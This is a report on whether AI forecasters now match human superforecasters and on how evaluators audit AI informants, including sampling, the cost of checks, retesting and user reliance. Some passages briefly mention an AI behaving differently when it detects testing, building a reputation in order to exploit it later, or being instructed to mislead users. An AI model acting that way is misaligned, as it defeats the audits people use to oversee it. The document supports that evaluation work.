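The superforecasters still led the overall table in July, but the Forecasting Research Institute couldn't statistically distinguish several AI systems from them. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

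The institute added that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link between them and the AI systems' forecasts grows less reliable over time, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. The timing was not very surprising, since Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027, in a paper earlier that year, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

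Other people repeated the claim with less caution. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was citing the institute's statement as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

### Two-year-old human forecasts

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's statement. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, and stands to lose business if customers decide that AI is just as good. Even so, its main objection is correct, and the institute had already made the same point. The AI systems keep improving, while the humans they are compared with answered only once, in July 2024.

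Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, although research on earlier tournaments found that teams beat individuals. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had reported an average of about eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 on a typical client job. It added that AI developers now know exactly what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

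A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one AI model with the median of a group of superforecasters. A system that matches that median is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone. This objection matters less for Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

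The age of the forecasts matters because the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have no questions in common. On market questions, the comparison depends entirely on how far each side beat the market of its own time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved questions and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. These margins are comparable only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If more traders now use AI, the market may be harder to beat, and Cassi's margin would understate its skill. If the betting boom has brought in many careless gamblers, the market may be easier to beat, and the margin would overstate Cassi's skill.

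Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the probabilities its own superforecasters gave on the day before the election with the prices on Polymarket, a betting site. It didn't include any AI systems. Across 16 races the superforecasters had a better Brier score, 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. About two fifths of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan, so one correct hunch that Democrats would do well could explain most of the result.

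Comparing leaderboard figures from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty, which the institute adds to the scores before converting them. That average had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved.

The best AI system in August was substantially better than the best in April, although the top index rose only from 75.8 to 76.6. The two scores are on different scales, and the April leader would have scored only about 72 on the August scale, roughly level with the market. The improvement came from a new entry that Cassi submitted in May.

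### What the forecasters added to the price

Everyone who answered the market questions, human or AI, could see the market price. A forecaster who submitted that price as their forecast would get a respectable score without knowing anything about the events, and Dominus calculated that score.

A forecaster that could submit the market's price on the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. The average difficulty in August was 0.0769, so its index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. But entrants see a price that is ten days older, with a Brier score about 0.0076 worse, so an entrant that only copied this price would have an index of 70.9.

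| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute ran its test models on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price typically raised a model's index by 15.7 points, but the models would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged. They lacked the search tools that tournament entrants can use, so the 51.5 probably understates what a good system could do without a price.

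Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better.

Dominus describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", which is slightly too harsh. The test uses the adjusted score, which compares each forecast with the price on the due date, but entrants were given an older price. An entrant that simply copied the older price would also lose to the newer one, and some of the 442 may have done little worse than that. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for tournament systems because they have tools, and a system that can search the web might find the latest price. Against the price entrants were given, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a copier. The other 69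 scored higher, though Dominus didn't test how many of them were merely lucky.

### Two entries named in advance

Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017, came close to beating the market convincingly. Neither p-value is impressive for the best of 527 entries. Under the correction Dominus used, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries, a p-value of 0.004 counts as a discovery only if at least 43 entries did about that well. Dominus also points out that about 90 entries could plausibly be exactly as good as the market, and that about two of those would look better than it by luck alone.

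But Dominus didn't find these two by searching through the results. The institute had named Cassi's system in July, and Good Judgment's reply had named the superforecasters. A test planned for only two forecasters needs a p-value below 0.025 for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and both pass.

This argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The institute chose the superforecasters as its human standard before anyone knew how they would score. But it singled out Cassi's system because the system already led the leaderboard, on many of the same questions that Dominus analysed a few weeks later. So Cassi was still selected for winning a large contest, even though somebody else selected it. Its edge over the market needs confirming on questions that resolve after July.

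### Copying and judgment

Good Judgment suspects that leading AI systems just repackage market prices. The institute found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found nine forecast sets with a correlation above 0.99, and one leading anonymous entry within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions.

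Forecasts can resemble market prices for legitimate reasons. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will answer those questions similarly. Superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

Cassi has been open about how its system uses market prices. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described early in the year, the system made its own forecast first, then asked a language model to reconsider if the forecast was far from the market price. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. This is reasonable for a forecaster to do, and a system that only copied market prices would have needed luck to score 5.7 points above the copier's index.

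Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, and the AI's forecasts came from a backtest on decisions that had already been made.

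How much the copying matters depends on whether the evaluator's question has a market price. If it does, she can look up the price herself, so an AI forecaster is useful to her only if it improves on that price. If it doesn't, a score that a system earned when it could see market prices may greatly overstate how well it will do on her question.

### When a test finds no difference

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It would also describe Dan and Eva, whose ten questions were too few to show which of them was better. A p-value of 0.41 also doesn't mean there is a 41% probability that two forecasters are equal.

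To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator has to decide in advance how big a gap between them would matter. She then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether the whole interval falls within that limit.

ForecastBench can't yet pass such a test on market questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters there is 0.0220 − 0.0173 = 0.0047. Judging by the confidence intervals Dominus gives for the two scores, the standard error of this lead is about 0.012, so its confidence interval runs from a human lead of about 0.02 to an AI lead of about 0.03. Either lead would be bigger than the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market. Cassi's first place on these questions is therefore almost no evidence that it is better than the superforecasters, and weak evidence that it is equally good.

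The main remedy is to collect more human forecasts. If superforecasters answered four times as many market questions, the uncertainty in their own score would halve.

### Metaculus's live contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and ten of its Pros, people it picks for their excellent records on its site. Both sides answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one, does the same for ten leading bots, and scores each question as follows:

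Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
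| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team did as badly as if it had given 65% to every outcome the Pros gave 80%. In the summer of 2026, the equivalent figure was 79.8%. The improvement between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026 is nearly four standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

The small change from spring to summer could easily be luck. The summer contest is weaker evidence of equality than the spring one, despite its higher two-sided p-value (0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), against about 0.49 for spring). The summer interval in the table, worked out from the score and the p-value, is much wider because the gap varied more from question to question. The spring result would only just have satisfied an evaluator who had decided beforehand that a gap of five points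 wouldn't matter, and the summer result would not have satisfied her.

She can get a better estimate by averaging the results of the two contests, giving more weight to the more precise one. This gives a Pro lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a Pro lead of about 4 points to a bot lead of about 2. A 4-point lead is roughly what one side gains by giving 80% to an outcome that occurs, if the other side gives it 77%.

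This design also deals with several of Good Judgment's other complaints. The Pros could read and discuss each other's forecasts, and the bots couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot that made the team by luck had no advantage in the comparison.

Other doubts remain. In the spring contest, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so the bots may have seen news that came too late for some of the Pros. The questions also resolved within months. And since bots can search the web, they may have found betting odds on some of the same events, so the contests don't show how well they would do without them.

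Individual scores favour the humans a little more. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, pros took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. But the ranking includes so many bots that a few will place too high or too low by luck.

In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, including first. de Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, and he works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests. A year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match, which seems right because anyone can enter and the leaders were partly lucky.

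### How far the evidence goes

The Metaculus contests make the institute's word "likely" reasonable, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench alone would leave the question of parity open, but the contests used fresh human forecasts and a different scoring method, and the gap was still small. Good Judgment's reply mentions Metaculus's report that its Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That was a fair description of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but not of 2026.

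Alexander's claim of "equal or beat" is stronger than these results support. Humans finished slightly ahead in both 2026 team contests, and Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions could easily be luck. The Metaculus Cup is the best evidence for "beat", but it is a single ranking of individuals in which chance plays a large part.

The AI systems that have caught up are also a select group, mostly specialised programs that search for news and combine many forecasts. Alexander puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind them. In the summer contest, Wilson's combination of the best ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but his combination of all 274 scored −12.08. A customer who buys an "AI forecaster" because of these headlines could easily get one outside the best ten.

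Good Judgment has a stronger case about the questions its clients ask, which often concern unprecedented situations with little data and no market price. Neither contest included many questions like these. Good Judgment says that AI hasn't matched its superforecasters in its own client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and outsiders can't check the claim. Alexander accepts that nobody yet knows how well the AI systems' success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

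The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The results will be most useful if the superforecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, including some questions that have no market price. Good Judgment has objected that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock", because the AI systems would keep improving while the new human forecasts aged.

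## Deciding how far to rely on an informant, and when to test again

An evaluator usually has to act before anyone settles a dispute like the one over ForecastBench. She can often do so without knowing which informant is best, as long as she knows roughly how much harm an informant's errors would do and how much effort it would take to catch them.

### When checking pays

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their contracts. A clerk can check an answer for $2, and an error that nobody catches costs the company $100 on average. If a share e of the answers are wrong, leaving them unchecked costs 100e dollars per answer. If the clerk catches every error, checking all the answers pays when:

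100e > 2, or e > 2%

The evaluator audits 100 randomly chosen answers and finds 4 errors. Her best estimate of the error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. The range includes 2%, so the audit doesn't settle whether checking is worthwhile.

She should keep checking for now, because stopping could be a much more expensive mistake. Checking everything wastes 40 cents per answer if the true error rate is 1.6%, whereas not checking wastes $7.80 per answer if the rate is 9.8%. Checking also enlarges the audit at no extra cost if the clerk records each result. If 4% of answers continue to be wrong, the interval after 400 answers will be about 2.5% to 6.4%, and she will know that checking saves money. Showing that she can safely stop may take longer. If only 1% of answers are wrong, she will need about 800 answers to bring the upper limit just below 2%.

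If a careless clerk catches only half of the errors, each check is worth half as much, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4%. The evaluator can measure how many he catches by slipping some known errors into his pile.

She can also check only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose she asks the chatbot each of 1,000 questions several times, and it contradicts itself on 200 of them. Those 200 include 30 of its 40 errors.

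| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Check everything | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Check the 200 | $400 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

Checking the other 800 wouldn't pay, because only 1.25% of them are wrong.

### When one error could be catastrophic

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a mistake that leads to a $1 million lawsuit. Such mistakes add $100 to the average cost of an unchecked answer, while ordinary errors add only $4. An audit of 100 answers has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

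If a check costs $2 and an error costs $1 million, checking is worthwhile when the error occurs more than once in 500,000 answers. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need 1.5 million answers without such an error to show that it is rarer than that. She can't afford an audit of that size, so she should check every answer that could lead to a lawsuit, however good the chatbot's record is.

Even this may not be enough. If the clerk misses one in ten of these errors, the missed ones still cost $10 per answer on average. If the chatbot saves the company only $5 per answer, the company shouldn't use it for these questions at all. Alternatively, the company could limit the damage, for example by requiring a manager to approve any refund above $1,000. If a single lawsuit would bankrupt the company, these averages understate the danger, because the company wouldn't survive to collect the savings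 on later answers.

### Drawing the audit sample

The evaluator should use a random number generator to choose which of the chatbot's real answers to check. Customer complaints are a poor substitute, because customers complain only about errors they notice. Answers from real work also have an advantage over answers to specially written test questions, because an AI system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

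A purely random sample may contain too few of the answers that matter most. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 500 are about doses and the rest are about matters such as opening hours. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten dose answers. The evaluator therefore picks 100 at random from each group, and finds 8 errors among the dose answers and 2 among the others.

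Half of her sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the chatbot's work, so she can't use the raw error rate of 10 in 200, or 5%. She has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.3%

She can then decide separately for each group. If a wrong dose costs $1,000 on average, a $2 check pays whenever more than 0.2% of the dose answers are wrong, so she has all of them checked. If an error about opening hours costs $20, a check pays only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong. The confidence interval for the error rate of the routine answers runs from about 0.6% to 7%, so she can stop checking those. Sampling high-stakes answers separately also offers some protection against an informant that builds a good reputation on harmless questions to exploit it later.

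The audit should continue after the full checks stop. For example, she could audit 50 random routine answers every month and return to full checking if at least four are wrong. If the error rate stays at 2%, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 12%, the next month's sample has an 87% chance of raising the alarm. If it rises to only 5%, the chance is 24%, but full checking of these answers still wouldn't be worthwhile at that rate.

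### Does short-term accuracy carry over to long-term questions?

A forecaster's record on short-term questions may not help an evaluator judge their forecasts about the year 2100, which nobody can check yet. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares accuracy on these 38 with the same people's forecasts of disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

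Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the long-term risks, so an evaluator can't use their records to choose between optimists and pessimists. Short-term skill could still be useful for long-term questions, since nobody yet knows whose long-term forecasts are right. The test was also fairly weak, because it had only 38 questions, several of them about closely related subjects. The participants easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that recent trends would continue.

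The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the subject experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

An evaluator choosing between two long-term views should look for short-term questions on which their predictions differ widely. If optimists and pessimists about 2100 expect the same events over the next five years, those events can't show which group is right.

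### New subjects and new versions

The superforecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but each group did better on some subjects. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

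An evaluator can use a record in one subject as a starting guess about another, but should give it much less weight. Suppose a chatbot made 10 errors in 500 answers about tax, or 2%, and she now wants to use it for employment law. She decides that the whole tax record is worth about as much as 20 answers on employment law, which at 2% would contain 0.4 errors. She then tests 30 real answers on employment law and finds 6 errors. Her new estimate is:

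(0.4 + 6) / (20 + 30) ≈ 13%

If she had pooled all 530 answers, she would have got 3%, because the tax record would have far outweighed the new evidence. The figure of 20 is a judgment, and it should be lower if the subjects have less in common.

A new version of an AI system needs the same caution, even if it scores better than the old one. Suppose the old version got 92 of 100 test questions right and the new one gets 94. The new version may have corrected six errors and introduced four. A user who had learned which kinds of question the old version could handle may wrongly expect the new one to get those four right. The improvement could also easily be due to chance. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, ten changed answers would split six to four or more unevenly, in either direction, about 75% of the time.

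Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know about a new version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that developers make many updates silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports tests of answers about voting in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Google's AI answers changed between the two rounds by amounts that varied by topic, so an evaluator couldn't have corrected the old results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

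### The chatbot voting test

An audit can also mislead if the evaluator tests a different set-up from the one people use. In autumn 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI services on election questions. Gardner, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters ask.

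In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, so the average is a poor guide to any of them. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

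NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported the developers' responses. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its API, which lets programmers send questions to a model without going through the chatbot app. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

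Anthropic's objection is plausible. The company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published 12 days before the nonprofit's figures, mentions measures that direct people to accurate voting information. A test that bypassed such measures would make Claude look worse than it is in the app. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, after Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers had judged about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate, including one from a Meta model that said Californians could vote by text message.

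Test results from a model's API may not hold for its chatbot app, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that an app may add its own instructions and remember earlier conversations, both of which can change an answer. Auditors often use the API anyway, because copying thousands of answers from an app by hand is slow.

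How well the nonprofit's reply answers the objection depends on what "comparable" means. Suppose it had asked 100 questions through each interface and found errors in 33% of the answers both times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 13 percentage points either side of zero, so the app's error rate could be well below the API's. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 680 questions on each interface. But even if its error rate were 13 points lower, the app would be wrong about one time in five, far too often for someone who needs to know a registration deadline.

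A voter can decide when to check an answer even while the dispute continues. If 5.9% of answers are misleading, checking the official election website is worthwhile whenever acting on a misleading answer would be more than 17 times as bad as the trouble of checking.

### Do users adjust their own reliance?

An accurate audit is useful only if people act on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments with AI assistants that were right 71% or 64% of the time. It measures over-reliance as switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance as refusing to switch to a correct one.

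Relying too little on an informant can lead to worse decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of these. They made the right choice about 64% of the time overall, so they would have done better by always following the AI. More detailed advice with explanations raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, but mainly because they followed the AI more often. They didn't get better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

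Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an AI's record. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI supported either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average). Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. Only some were told the right answer after each question. The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer on the fifth question.

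| Type of advice | Feedback | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The AI's record made no clear difference to how much students relied on it unless they got feedback. With feedback, they adjusted their reliance a great deal, but this also left them vulnerable to being misled when an AI that had always been right started arguing for something false.

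Feedback was less effective when students were unsure of their own answers. In an earlier experiment with questions of this kind, 61% accepted the AI's final answer even after seeing it give four wrong ones. Students could tell that this AI was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. It had been told to mislead them. In a version without feedback, students rated an always-wrong AI as wrong somewhat more often than an always-right one, but about 90% followed the AI on the last question in both cases.

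The participants were psychology students with little to lose, and they had only five short conversations. Real users may learn more over months, but they seldom find out so quickly and clearly whether an answer was right. People who rely on their own sense of when to doubt an AI can do badly, like the participants who would have made better choices by always following the AI that was right 75% of the time. An evaluator should therefore show users the audit results and give them a fixed rule for which answers to check.

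### When to test again

The evaluator should return to full checking and start a new audit when any of the following happens:

- The developer releases a new version, or changes the system's instructions, search tools or safeguards.
- Users move from one way of reaching the system to another, such as from the API to an app.
- People start asking about a new subject, in another language, or about events further ahead.
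- The facts change. A chatbot that was right about voting deadlines in spring may be wrong after a court ruling in September.
- A human informant changes employer, gets a new financial interest or is about to retire.
- An uncaught error becomes more expensive. If the cost rises from $100 to $1,000, checking pays above 0.2% instead of 2%, and the old audit is probably too small to show which side of that line the informant is on.
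- The monthly audit raises an alarm, or someone outside reports a serious error.
- The test questions become public.

The evaluator also needs to test regularly because developers can update an AI system without announcing it. She can ask the system the same 20 questions every week, choosing questions whose right answers don't change. If several answers differ from their usual pattern, the developer may have changed something, and the evaluator should run a full audit on fresh questions. She shouldn't treat the score on the 20 questions as a measure of accuracy, because a new version could get all of them right and still be worse on other questions.
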